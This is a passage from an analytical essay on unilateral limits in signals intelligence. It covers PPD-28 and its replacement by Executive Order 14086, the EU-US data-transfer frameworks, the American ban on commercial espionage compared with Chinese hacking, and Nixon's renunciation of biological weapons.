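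Americans benefit from this ruling because it protects foreigners abroad. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* allows protection abroad to differ from protection at home, so Americans may still get less than Germans do. But they have rights that a court will enforce, which PPD-28 never gave Germans.

Manpearl and Slick were therefore right about Germany at the time they wrote, seven months before the ruling. The ruling does not count as reciprocity either. The court reasoned from Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, and from international human rights. It acted on a complaint from journalists, against the wishes of the government that had written the law under challenge. Snowden's disclosures probably prompted both Obama and the German complainants to act, without either influencing the other. Machtiger thought the ruling might start a trend among Western governments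 towards protections similar to or stronger than those in PPD-28.

### Britain and the OECD declaration

Britain fits Manpearl and Slick's argument less well, because its Investigatory Powers Act dates from 2016, three years before their essay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum in Support of Designation of the United Kingdom* describes the act's safeguards for Americans. Britain may intercept communications in bulk if the main purpose is to obtain messages sent or received by people outside the British Islands. A minister must approve the warrant, and then an independent Judicial Commissioner, who has held high judicial office, must agree that it is necessary and proportionate. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can appeal to the head of the commissioners, whose decision is final.

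Under British law, analysts may examine the collected material only for operational purposes listed in the warrant, and they must record why each selection is necessary. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to a tribunal. PPD-28 did not require a judge to approve bulk collection or create a tribunal, so British law was stronger on both points.

It was weaker on other points. The act lets ministers approve warrants on three broad grounds: national security, serious crime, and economic well-being where it bears on national security. Britain also collects data in bulk on its own territory, which American law forbids US agencies to do in the United States. The act also protects Americans less than people in Britain. An agency normally needs a further, targeted warrant to select and read the intercepted messages of someone known to be in the British Islands, but not those of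 an American in the United States. Manpearl and Slick could fairly say that this falls short of PPD-28's aim of handling foreigners' information by the standards a country applies to its own people, but they go too far if they mean that Americans had no comparable protection.

The Justice Department attributes much of the British system to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2008 that court found that an older British interception law violated the right to privacy, partly because the government had not published its procedures for storing, sharing and searching what it collected. In 2021 it ruled against parts of the law that the 2016 act had replaced. According to the department, the act had already dealt with most of the faults the judges identified, and Britain made further changes afterwards. Britain was responding to a court that had been ruling on its surveillance laws since 1984,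 and PPD-28 does not seem to have played a part.

American influence is most likely in a declaration that members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in December 2022. It sets out principles for government access to personal data held by companies, including legitimate aims, approval, oversight, transparency and redress. It contains all four of Kerry's principles. But the Strasbourg court had been developing similar requirements for years, so the resemblance does not show who influenced whom.

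The declaration also required little of its signatories. The Justice Department describes it as setting out legal protections that Britain and the United States already shared. It covers government access to data that companies hold, which leaves out much of what intelligence agencies do, such as intercepting the signal from a foreign leader's phone. The signatories wanted companies to be able to send data across borders, and the United States promised to count compliance in a country's favour when deciding whether to permit such transfers.

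### Russia and China

There is little evidence about how Russia or China responded. Manpearl and Slick presumed that Russian, Chinese and Iranian leaders were suspicious or confused when the United States offered privacy protections to their citizens, if they believed the offer at all. Neither Russia nor China belongs to the OECD, and neither has publicly adopted a comparable limit on spying on foreigners. China made a promise about trade-secret theft in 2015, but it was responding to a different American rule.

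Russia was moving away from outside supervision. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russian law on intercepting mobile phone calls lacked adequate safeguards against abuse. The case concerned surveillance inside Russia. Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022.

It is also hard to show that Russia or China exploited PPD-28, since both would have kept spying on Americans anyway. They would have gained from the directive only if it caused American agencies to miss something. This is possible, but PPD-28 explicitly allowed agencies to use even bulk data to detect espionage and other threats from foreign powers, which covers most of what the US government would want to know about Russian and Chinese operations.

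### What the directive cost the agencies

Manpearl and Slick write that the directive takes intelligence officers away from other work, because they spend hours finding foreigners' personal information in intercepted messages, removing it from reports and documenting that they have followed the rules. They add that the directive might also make agencies more cautious in general, which would be nearly impossible to measure.

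Their most serious concern is lost evidence. Suppose an agency happened to intercept an unremarkable engineer's email in 2015 and deleted it in 2020. In 2022 the engineer joins a foreign missile programme. An analyst searches for the engineer's name and finds nothing, though the deleted email would have shown who the engineer's friends and employers were.

They had no figures for these drawbacks and asked the administration to estimate them in a classified review. They were therefore relying on judgment when they expected the drawbacks to outweigh the "scant diplomatic gains," though Slick had the experience to make an informed one. According to the NSA, it already deleted unexamined messages that quickly before PPD-28, so the engineer's email would probably have been deleted anyway. The CIA changed its practices more, so it is more likely to have lost something. Even a classified review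 might miss such losses, because an agency cannot easily tell what a deleted record would have contributed.

### Proposals to demand something in return

If the administration could not abolish the limits, Manpearl and Slick wanted it to offer them only to countries that gave Americans similar and credible safeguards. They cite a 2016 paper by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which proposed that foreign citizens keep PPD-28's protections only if their governments enacted comparable ones within a year. Machtiger's suggested revisions also include demanding reciprocity from other countries and working on international norms.

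They had a precedent in the Judicial Redress Act of 2015. The law lets citizens of designated European countries sue the US government if it mishandles their personal information, and Washington decides which countries to designate.

A conditional offer gives other governments a reason to act that PPD-28 did not. If German citizens had stood to lose protection in 2017, their government might have been less willing to leave Americans out of its law. But carrying out the threat would have harmed the United States, which was using the same protections to persuade Europe to let American companies handle Europeans' data. The scheme would also have been awkward to run. Intercepted emails do not usually show the sender's nationality, so agencies would have had to investigate people of no intelligence interest to find out which rules applied to them.

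### What Europe gave instead

Since 1995, EU law has prohibited companies from sending personal data to other countries unless an exception applies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can lift the restriction for a country by finding that it protects personal data adequately. From 2000, American companies relied on such a finding, known as Safe Harbor. In October 2015, the EU's Court of Justice annulled it in a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. Manpearl and Slick report that one of the court's concerns was how easily US intelligence agencies could obtain Europeans' data from American firms.

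Technology companies pressed for a replacement for the Safe Harbor data-transfer agreement, and negotiators quickly produced Privacy Shield. European officials regarded PPD-28's safeguards as critical to it. By October 2019 nearly 5,000 organisations had joined Privacy Shield.

Privacy Shield is the strongest evidence against the claim that PPD-28 brought only small gains. In return, the EU allowed American companies to keep moving Europeans' data to the United States. It did not limit anyone's spying, and was poorly placed to do so because its treaties leave national security to the member states. But Obama had listed lost trust in American firms among his reasons for acting, so permission to move data was closer to what he wanted than a German promise not to collect Americans' emails.

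Manpearl and Slick thought it had been a mistake to tie national security policy to a commercial negotiation, but conceded that separating the two might now be impossible. They also acknowledged that the commercial risk might be too great for the administration to abolish the limits.

This probably explains why the Trump administration kept the directive after reviewing it in 2017. Most observers had expected President Donald Trump to rescind it. Three days before he took office, two former officials, Cameron Kerry and Alan Raul, published an essay making the economic case for keeping PPD-28 and Privacy Shield. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced the outcome of the review without explaining it, but Manpearl and Slick presume that officials feared the EU's reaction and the harm to American business from losing Privacy Shield. PPD-28 had also changed little at the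 NSA, so rescinding it would have gained the administration less than the directive's critics supposed.

### The 2020 judgment

Schrems went back to court, and on 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice annulled Privacy Shield too, in the judgment known as Schrems II. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, attributes both annulments to American surveillance laws and the lack of judicial remedies.

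PPD-28 had helped to secure Privacy Shield, but it did not persuade the judges to uphold the agreement. They found that even with the directive's limits, American surveillance was not confined to what was strictly necessary, and that the directive gave Europeans no rights they could enforce in court. Under Privacy Shield, a State Department under secretary heard complaints about surveillance, but the judges did not think this official was independent enough or could bind the intelligence agencies.

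Obama had been able to create PPD-28 quickly, and without Congress, partly because it gave foreigners no legal claims. Because of the judgment, his successors had to offer some kind of tribunal to get a third data agreement.

### Twelve permitted objectives

On 7 October 2022 President Joseph Biden signed Executive Order 14086, *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (Biden, 2022). The order allows agencies to collect signals intelligence only when necessary to advance an approved intelligence priority and in proportion to that priority's importance. It keeps PPD-28's wording that collection should be "as tailored as feasible". Necessity and proportionality are the tests European courts use.

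All collection must also serve at least one of twelve objectives. Eight of these concern protection against particular dangers:

- foreign military forces
- terrorism and hostage-taking
- espionage, sabotage and assassination
- weapons of mass destruction
- cyber attacks
- threats to American or allied personnel
- international crime
- interference with elections, government property or infrastructure

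Three others allow agencies to study foreign governments, foreign organisations that may pose a threat, and global problems such as climate change and disease. The last allows work that improves the agencies' ability to pursue the rest.

The objective on foreign governments covers their "capabilities, intentions, or activities", as long as the aim is to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. This is so broad that an agency could probably use it to justify listening to a friendly country's ministers. The president can also add objectives, and can keep an addition secret if publishing it would endanger national security.

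The rules on bulk collection changed more. Before collecting in bulk, an agency must determine that it cannot reasonably get the information through targeted collection. There are still six permitted uses, but the list replaces PPD-28's general reference to threats and activities by foreign powers with a reference to espionage, sabotage, assassination and other intelligence activities.

The order also narrows the temporary-data exemption that had worried EFF and Severson. Data that an agency acquires to find a target's messages is now exempt from the bulk rules only if the agency uses it solely for the first technical stage and deletes it as soon as that stage is finished.

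### How a complaint works

Suppose the teacher in Lisbon believes that the NSA has unlawfully read emails that her American provider stores in the United States. Under the White House order, she complains to a public authority in Portugal, which passes the complaint to the civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That officer examines the classified records and can order the agencies to correct a violation, for example by deleting data or recalling a report.

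The teacher then receives a fixed reply that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or led to a decision requiring a remedy. She does not learn which, or whether anyone was watching her.

The teacher can appeal to a new body, the Data Protection Review Court. Three judges hear the case, and they choose a special advocate with a security clearance to argue for her interests, because she cannot see the evidence. The judges come from outside the government, and the attorney general may remove them only for misconduct or similar reasons. Their decisions bind the intelligence agencies. She gets another fixed reply whatever they decide. At least every five years, the Commerce Department must ask the agencies whether they have declassified anything about her case and notify her if they have.

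This is much more than PPD-28 offered her, but the procedure covers only data transferred to the United States from a country that the attorney general has approved. If the NSA copied her email from a cable between Portugal and Brazil, and the message never went to the United States, she may have no valid complaint. Her brother has a further problem, because Brazil is not an approved country.

### The test for a qualifying state

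To approve a country, or a group such as the EU, the attorney general must find that it meets three conditions. First, its laws must require appropriate safeguards when its intelligence agencies handle Americans' personal information transferred to its territory. Second, it must allow commercial data transfers to the United States, or be expected to. Third, approval must serve American national interests. The attorney general can withdraw approval if any of these conditions stops being met.

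For the first time, the United States asked for protection for Americans in exchange for protecting foreigners. But the request was much weaker than the one Manpearl and Slick had proposed, because only the complaints procedure depends on it. The limits on collection, on bulk data and on keeping personal information protect people of every nationality, whatever their governments do. The first condition also concerns data sent to the other country, so it has less to do with messages that a foreign agency intercepts elsewhere.

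The Justice Department applied the test generously. In its memorandum on Britain, the department noted that the order does not require "identical or reciprocal safeguards" and called the standard deferential. The UK Government submitted evidence that it qualified. The case for Britain rested mainly on the 2016 act and the Strasbourg rulings, so Britain qualified largely with laws it already had.

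The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Order 14086* page lists the approvals. The attorney general designated the EU and the other countries of the European Economic Area on 30 June 2023, effective 11 July, the day after the Commission adopted the new EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Britain's designation took effect on 12 October 2023, when British rules permitting data transfers came into force, and Switzerland's followed in 2024. The timing shows how closely the two sides linked their concessions, with American officials giving Europeans a way to complain and European governments allowing data transfers.

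### What remains of PPD-28

On the day Biden signed the order, the White House also issued a memorandum revoking most of PPD-28.

| Part of PPD-28 | Since 7 October 2022 |
|---|---|
| **Section 1:** principles for collection | Revoked. The new order has its own principles and objectives |
| **Section 2:** limits on using bulk data | Revoked. The new order has a revised list of six uses |
| **Section 3:** review of sensitive targets | In force |
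| **Section 4:** foreigners' personal information | Revoked. The new order has its own rules on keeping and sharing it |
| **Section 5:** reports | Revoked |
| **Section 6:** general provisions | In force |
| **Classified annex** | In force |

The agencies had a year to update their procedures and kept using the PPD-28 versions until they did. According to the memorandum, section 3 and the annex survive because improper disclosure of signals intelligence can damage national security, so officials still need to weigh each activity's value against its risks. The surviving parts therefore serve mainly to protect the United States from another embarrassment like the Merkel affair. The memorandum does not mention Obama's separate promise about friendly leaders.

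PPD-28 ended differently from Stimson's closure. The Army quietly resumed codebreaking within about three years of the closure, whereas Biden replaced PPD-28 after almost nine years with an order that was stricter in most respects. The change was prompted by a European court, which had taken away a benefit that American companies wanted back, and not by a rival's behaviour.

### The bargain under strain, 2025–26

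The new arrangement depends on American institutions that a president can weaken. Executive Order 14086 encourages the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review the complaints system every year and certify publicly whether it is working. It also requires the attorney general to consult the board about appointing judges. In January 2025, Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few for a quorum. The Data Protection Review Court could continue without the board, but the court's decisions are secret, and without the board's reviews Europeans lost their best independent source of information about whether the court was working properly.

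Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had already asked the EU's courts to annul the framework. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. In September 2025 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, dismissed his case, judging the framework on the facts as they stood when the Commission adopted it in 2023. He appealed to the Court of Justice and was still waiting for a ruling as of 19 November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

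On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court gave critics another argument when it upheld, in Trump v. Slaughter, Trump's dismissal without cause of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC enforces the privacy promises companies make when they join the framework, and EU law requires an independent authority to supervise data protection. noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision and called for an orderly withdrawal from the framework. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, asked the European Commission to review it.

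US and EU officials told a conference in November that the framework was safe. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Commerce Department, said the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data.

Klingvall's distinction holds for the FTC, but noyb's second argument does concern surveillance. The Data Protection Review Court sits within the Justice Department, and its independence rests on an executive order that Trump could change at any time. Slaughter did not alter that order, but it may make the weakness harder to fix, since Congress now has less power to create agencies whose members a president cannot dismiss. A tribunal in the ordinary court system would avoid the problem, but Congress has not created one.

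Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge based partly on the ruling, but he had not filed it by mid-November. More than 3,700 organisations were then using the framework. If the Court of Justice annuls the framework, Executive Order 14086 will remain in force, but the attorney general could withdraw the EU's access to the complaints procedure. The White House would also lose its main commercial reason for keeping the limits that replaced PPD-28.

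## The American rule against stealing trade secrets for companies

American intelligence agencies may steal a foreign company's secrets to protect national security, but not to help American companies compete. Biden's order kept this limit from PPD-28, but the limit is much older than both. The CIA was stating it publicly by 1992, and China made no similar promise until 2015. The rule therefore tests unilateral restraint over a longer period than Stimson's closure of the Black Chamber or PPD-28's privacy safeguards.

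The United States does engage in economic espionage, and Goldsmith (2015), in *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage*, thought there was a lot of confusion about its exact scope. Under the American rule, whether the NSA may copy the files of a foreign jet engine maker, for example, depends on its purpose in doing so.

| What officials do with the files | Does the rule allow it? |
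|---|---|
| Estimate how well a rival's fighter aircraft will fly | Yes |
| Check whether the company sells to a country under sanctions | Yes |
| Tell another government that the company is bribing its officials | Yes |
| Help an American contractor improve a weapon for US forces | Probably |
| Give the design to an American company that makes airliner engines | No |

Burton's *Government Spying for Commercial Gain*, an early 1990s article on the CIA's website, places weapons contractors in a grey area. It counts their work as national security because they have already won the contract and the profit. But engineers who have seen a competitor's design may find it hard to forget when they return to civilian work.

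### The debate after the cold war

The end of the cold war put the rule in doubt. In April 1992 Robert Gates, the director of the CIA, said that nearly 40 per cent of policymakers' new requests for intelligence were about economics. But according to the Cato Institute, he had already told Time magazine that the agency would "not do commercial spying". When members of a congressional panel pressed him to seek foreign companies' secrets, he refused and offered only to help American companies protect their own.

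Stansfield Turner, an earlier CIA director, disagreed. "If we spy for military security, why shouldn't we spy for economic security?" he asked the Senate intelligence committee. Gates counted nearly 20 governments, including some allies, whose economic spying harmed American interests. The FBI had protested to the French government after finding French intelligence spying on IBM and Texas Instruments.

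Burton's case for the rule was mostly practical. If the CIA stole a battery design from a German carmaker and gave it to one American manufacturer, the others would probably sue. If it gave the design to all of them, the cost would rise and the secret would be much harder to keep. An American parent company might also pass the design to its divisions abroad. James Woolsey, who succeeded Gates at the CIA, doubted that officials could say which companies were American. He wondered about a company with headquarters in New York and most of its factories in Canada, and about a Canadian company that manufactured largely in Kentucky.

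Burton also doubted that stolen secrets would make American companies more competitive. The Soviet Union had spied successfully on Western industry for years and still fell behind. Companies that relied on theft might innovate less, and the government might get better results by spending the money on education and research.

Another argument against stealing secrets for companies, made by a former intelligence official quoted by Burton, was that foreign agencies would retaliate by spying more on American companies. Many governments were already spying on them, which weakened the argument, but they could still have done more. Burton feared that commercial spying would turn business competition into conflict between states, which, unlike companies, can raise armies. He proposed agreements in which governments would promise not to spy on one another for commercial gain, but the United States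 kept its rule without waiting for such an agreement.

The moral argument starts from the fact that all spying intrudes on someone. In *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, Bellaby argues that the ethical value of intelligence lies in protecting people from harm. By that standard, a company's higher profits are a poor reason to break into a competitor's files. Burton also asked whether it was fair for most citizens to pay taxes for spying that would profit a select few.

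Most of these reasons hold whatever other governments do, which helps to explain why the United States kept the rule for so long without reciprocity. The rule also seems to have suited the agencies. In a draft essay, the law professor Samuel Rascoff draws on it to argue that law-like limits can develop inside the intelligence community without outsiders imposing them (Rascoff 2015).

### Woolsey on bribery

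In 1996 the Aspin-Brown Commission, which reviewed American intelligence after the cold war, endorsed the ban. It reasoned in its chapter on *The Role of Intelligence* that the agencies exist to support the government, not the private sector. But it also wanted them to keep reporting cases in which foreign companies used bribes to beat American ones to a contract. The commission had heard that, over the previous three years, diplomatic action based on such reports had won American companies billions of dollars in foreign contracts they would otherwise have lost.

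Several friendly governments had complained about this practice. The complaints grew louder in 2000, after the British journalist Duncan Campbell reported to the European Parliament on Echelon, an American-led system for intercepting communications. Woolsey (2000) replied in *Why We Spy on Our Allies*, a Wall Street Journal article, that the United States had indeed spied on European companies. It did so, he wrote, "because you bribe".

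He explained the procedure at a State Department briefing that month, published as *Intelligence Gathering and Democracies*. When the agencies found a bribe, they told the State Department. An ambassador or a more senior official then told the government awarding the contract that Washington knew about it. That government might reconsider the bids on their merits or split the contract. If an American company won, it did not learn that intelligence had helped.

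Woolsey listed two other reasons for stealing foreign companies' secrets. The United States wanted to catch companies evading sanctions on countries such as Iraq and Libya, and it tracked goods with both civilian and military uses, such as supercomputers and certain chemicals. He did not consider any of this industrial espionage, a term he reserved for spying that directly benefits an industry.

The bribery exception shows how much the rule depends on definitions. The agencies gave American companies no secrets, yet the companies gained billions in business. Woolsey could reply that they gained only what honest competition would have given them. This is reasonable if the foreign competitor was in fact bribing, but the United States made that judgment in secret, and its own companies stood to benefit. Campbell replied in *Electronic Snoopers Plunder Our Rights* (The Wall Street Journal, 2000)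 that Woolsey had discussed only two of the three cases in Campbell's report, and that alleged bribery was not the reason for the American spying in the third.

### The wording in PPD-28 and Executive Order 14086

Section 1(c) of PPD-28 put the rule into a presidential directive. Agencies may collect "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" only to protect American or allied national security, not to give American companies or business sectors a commercial advantage. Section 2 repeats the ban for data collected in bulk.

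A footnote adds that certain economic purposes do not count as competitive advantage, "such as identifying trade or sanctions violations or government influence or direction". Bribery is not listed, but these are only examples, and Woolsey's reasoning would probably fit the exception.

Executive Order 14086 moved the ban into a list of prohibited objectives and dropped the footnote. It also requires an internal review before the Director of National Intelligence presents intelligence priorities to the president. The director's civil liberties officer must assess whether any of the priorities is likely to lead to prohibited collection. If the director disagrees with the officer, the president sees both views.

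Both orders cover only signals intelligence. When a CIA officer recruits an engineer at a foreign company, the older general policy that the Aspin-Brown Commission described applies instead. Neither order gives outsiders a way to confirm that a stolen design never reached an American company. Most of what the public knows about how the NSA treats foreign companies comes from leaks.

### Petrobras and Huawei

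In September 2013, TV Globo reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company and world leader in deep-water exploration. President Rousseff said that, if the reports were true, the spying was for American "economic and strategic" benefit, not counterterrorism, according to *Brazil's president demands U.S. explain alleged spying* (2013).

James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, answered that it was no secret that American agencies collected economic and financial information, which could give early warning of financial crises and reveal other governments' economic policies. He denied that the agencies stole trade secrets for American companies or gave them intelligence to improve their profits. SecurityWeek reported that TV Globo did not know the operation's scope or aims. The disclosure therefore showed that an oil company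 was a target, but not whether Rousseff or Clapper was right about the purpose.

*N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) described documents on Shotgiant, an operation the NSA began in 2007 against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. By 2010 the agency's hackers had entered the servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. They read messages from the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, and other executives, and copied the source code of some products. In an internal document, the agency wrote that it had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

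The NSA wanted to learn whether Huawei had links to the Chinese military. It also wanted to exploit Huawei's equipment to spy on the company's customers in countries such as Iran, Afghanistan and Pakistan. A security researcher interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Suspicions of China's Huawei Based Partly on NSA's Own Spy Tricks* explained that analysts could search source code for back doors and undiscovered flaws.

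Source code is among a technology company's most valuable trade secrets, so the NSA had taken the kind of secret that American officials accused China of taking. William Plummer, a Huawei executive in the United States, called this ironic. The White House repeated that it did not give intelligence to American companies to help them compete, and added, "Many countries cannot say the same."

These reports contain no evidence that an American company received Huawei's code or Petrobras's files, so the NSA seems to have kept to the rule. But the rule still allowed it to spy on Huawei while the US government was blocking the company's deals and urging allies not to buy its equipment. Those measures presumably helped Huawei's competitors, even if none of them ever saw its code.

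Spying that stayed within the rule could still hurt American companies. In *Reflections on U.S. Economic Espionage, Post-Snowden*, Goldsmith (2013) cited evidence that Snowden's disclosures had damaged some American business interests in China.

### A rule that suits the leader

Critics object that the United States ruled out the kind of spying it would lose least by giving up. Woolsey's defence of the rule supports this objection. He told European readers that most of their technology "just isn't worth our stealing", and at the briefing he said American companies by and large did not need foreign technology to stay ahead. A country trying to catch up has more to gain from copying, and it has fewer secrets of its own that others could steal.

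The distinction between national and economic security is also easier to draw for a country that is already rich. A government that considers industrial growth essential to its survival could reason as Turner did and reach the same conclusion. After the Huawei reports, Goldsmith (2014), in *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration*, called the American distinction "self-serving hairsplitting". He later wrote that he would welcome a rule of espionage that served American interests and hurt China's, but that he had "never seen" an explanation of its appeal that would convince people outside the United States.

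Peter Swire, a privacy scholar who had served on Obama's surveillance review group, argued in a post summarised in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Peter Swire on Economic Espionage* that companies invest in trade secrets before they bring a product to market. If competitors can steal those secrets, companies have less reason to invest, and everyone gets fewer inventions. This applies to Chinese inventors as much as American ones. But the benefit of protecting secrets comes slowly, while a stolen design is useful at once, so the argument should become more persuasive to a government as its own companies acquire secrets worth protecting.

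Despite the objection, the United States did give something up. Turner and several members of Congress thought commercial spying would be worth doing, and Woolsey admitted that American companies were behind in some fields. But the sacrifice was probably small, and Chinese officials had little reason to regard it as a concession.

### Two decades without a match

China did not follow the American example. In 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its source code. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, says the same operation targeted several dozen other companies, including Intel and Morgan Stanley. In 2011 a US intelligence report named China and Russia as the worst economic spies on the internet. It put the possible cost as high as $398 billion, but according to Fox News' *Economic Espionage a Growing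 Threat*, it also called the losses almost impossible to calculate.

Public exposure did not stop the hacking either. In 2013 an outside investigation traced some of the most aggressive attacks to Unit 61398, a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. A year later, American officials told Sanger and Perlroth that the pace had, if anything, increased.

In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of Unit 61398 with economic espionage and related crimes, the first such case against Chinese military hackers. According to ITIF, the officers targeted technology at Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors, and Alcoa's internal discussions about a partnership with a Chinese state-owned company. At SolarWorld, a solar panel maker, they took lawyers' messages about a case accusing Chinese manufacturers of selling below a fair price.

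The SolarWorld theft shows how similar American and Chinese spying could be. PPD-28 allowed the NSA to spy on a foreign manufacturer to find out whether it was violating trade rules. The United States objected to the theft because the Chinese officers had acted to benefit particular companies.

The five officers were in China and unlikely to face trial, so the charges mainly embarrassed Beijing. In the summer of 2015 the Obama administration added a threat of economic sanctions, which could have cost Chinese companies money. On 10 September Clapper told Congress that Chinese hackers were still targeting economic data and intellectual property. He said better American security could raise "the cost and risk if China persists", as quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Chinese Cyber Attacks Target Wide Range of U.S. Interests*.

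### The promise of September 2015

In September 2015, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. China had accepted, at least in words, a rule the United States already followed.

The promise was narrower than much of the reporting suggested. The Diplomat's *What US Experts Get Wrong About Economic Espionage* (2015) pointed out that both governments remained free to collect economic intelligence. The promise also covered only theft by computer, so a Chinese agency could keep it and still recruit an employee to copy documents by hand.

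In August 2017 Xiaorong You, an engineer at Coca-Cola, photographed her computer screen to get around the company's security measures and take formulas for food-can coatings. The coatings had cost several companies about $120 million to develop. A Chinese company had agreed to help her obtain government awards in return for the formulas. An American jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021.

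Two months after the promise, the leaders of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, adopted similar language. This was the widest support the American rule ever received. But the G20 created no way to check compliance, and members that had never stolen secrets for their companies gave up nothing by agreeing.

### Did the hacking stop?

The best evidence that China kept its word comes from FireEye, an American cybersecurity company. It counted 60 network compromises by China-backed groups in early 2013 and fewer than 10 by mid-2016. If American officials were right that the pace was still rising in March 2014, most of the fall came later, during the period of the indictment, the sanctions threat and the promise.

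However, the fall has at least two other explanations. China was reorganising its armed forces, and at the end of 2015 it moved much of the army's hacking into a new command, which could have interrupted operations whatever Xi had promised. The hackers may also have become harder to detect, and security companies can count only the intrusions they find. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom ITIF quotes, warned that "absence of evidence is not the same thing as evidence of absence".

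These explanations can all be partly true. For example, if China wanted to professionalise its hackers, it might have dropped some crude commercial theft, kept the most valuable operations and hidden them better. Xi would then have gained diplomatic credit for a change China was already making.

Later American charges suggest that any pause was incomplete or short. In 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, with stealing from companies in many industries between 2006 and 2018. In 2021 it charged people connected with the ministry's Hainan branch over a campaign from 2011 to 2018. The IP Commission (2019), an independent American group on intellectual property theft, recounts that a US trade investigation also concluded in 2018 that China was unfairly targeting critical American technology to dominate strategic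 industries.

The charges do not prove a breach in every case. Both hacking campaigns began before the September 2015 promise, and the Hainan group's targets included defence contractors, which are legitimate targets under the American rule. But the group also attacked an airline and an aircraft servicing company, and both campaigns continued for more than two years after the promise. Goldsmith concluded in 2018 that Chinese commercial theft "never came close to ceasing". He is probably right about Chinese theft as a whole, although hacking probably fell for a time, judging by FireEye's figures.

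A later Lawfare essay judged that the attempt to create an international norm had already failed by the time Biden signed Executive Order 14086. Neither China nor the G20 had renewed its 2015 promise.

### What the pressure added

Before 2014 China had little reason to stop stealing trade secrets for its companies. The United States would not steal Chinese secrets for American companies even if China continued, and it had too many practical objections to commercial spying to threaten convincingly to do the same. China gained from its own theft, and American restraint added little to those gains beyond keeping Chinese companies' secrets from American competitors.

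The indictment and the threatened sanctions gave China something to lose, and it made its promise within sixteen months of the charges. The sequence does not prove that pressure caused the promise, but more than twenty years of American abstention had produced nothing comparable. Pressure was less effective at enforcing the promise. American prosecutors charged the Hainan group a decade after its campaign began, long after its sponsors had obtained the stolen material.

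The earlier restraint probably still helped. Obama could ask Xi to accept a rule that the United States already observed, and American prosecutors could charge Chinese officers with stealing for companies without having to defend the same practice at home. Both would have been much harder if the United States had shared stolen designs with its own companies.

The Lawfare essay discusses whether the United States should now abandon its taboo. Doing so would let Washington threaten to steal secrets in return. That threat would matter more in industries where Chinese companies have moved ahead than it did when Woolsey dismissed European technology. But officials would still have to decide which American companies received the secrets, and those companies would become more attractive targets for Chinese retaliation.

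## Three other cases of one side going first: biological weapons, nuclear withdrawals and commercial spyware

China took more than twenty years to match the American rule on trade secrets, and did so only under threat of sanctions. Other American limits drew much faster responses. Mikhail Gorbachev answered George H. W. Bush's nuclear withdrawals of 1991 within eight days. When a 2023 order limited American use of commercial spyware, ten governments joined Washington in a statement on the subject the same month. Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 helped produce a treaty, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly broke. Only the spyware order concerns spying, but more is known about how the Soviet Union behaved in the two weapons cases, because it collapsed and some of its officials talked.

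### Nixon renounces biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would confine its research to defence. The Army had been developing such weapons since the Second World War. Members of Congress pointed out that he had not mentioned toxins, the poisons that living things produce, and in February 1970 he renounced those too.

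The announcement followed a review that began with a White House memorandum of 28 May, which the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* lists as a key document. Nixon's exact reasons remain unclear. Germs act slowly and can drift back on the side that releases them, so many officials doubted their value in battle. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

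In *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a "poor man's atomic bomb". By giving them up, Nixon could imply that they were not worth the effort. Tucker calls this message misleading, because secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. He also notes that Nixon faced criticism over the use of herbicides in Vietnam, and that renouncing biological weapons was a way to answer some of it without giving up the herbicides.

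The United States therefore gave up a working weapon, but one it thought it could do without.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons a few months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union insisted on including chemical weapons until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. Nixon's decision made the treaty easy for Washington to support, since the United States was already destroying the weapons it would prohibit.

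The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because a laboratory or factory that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons.

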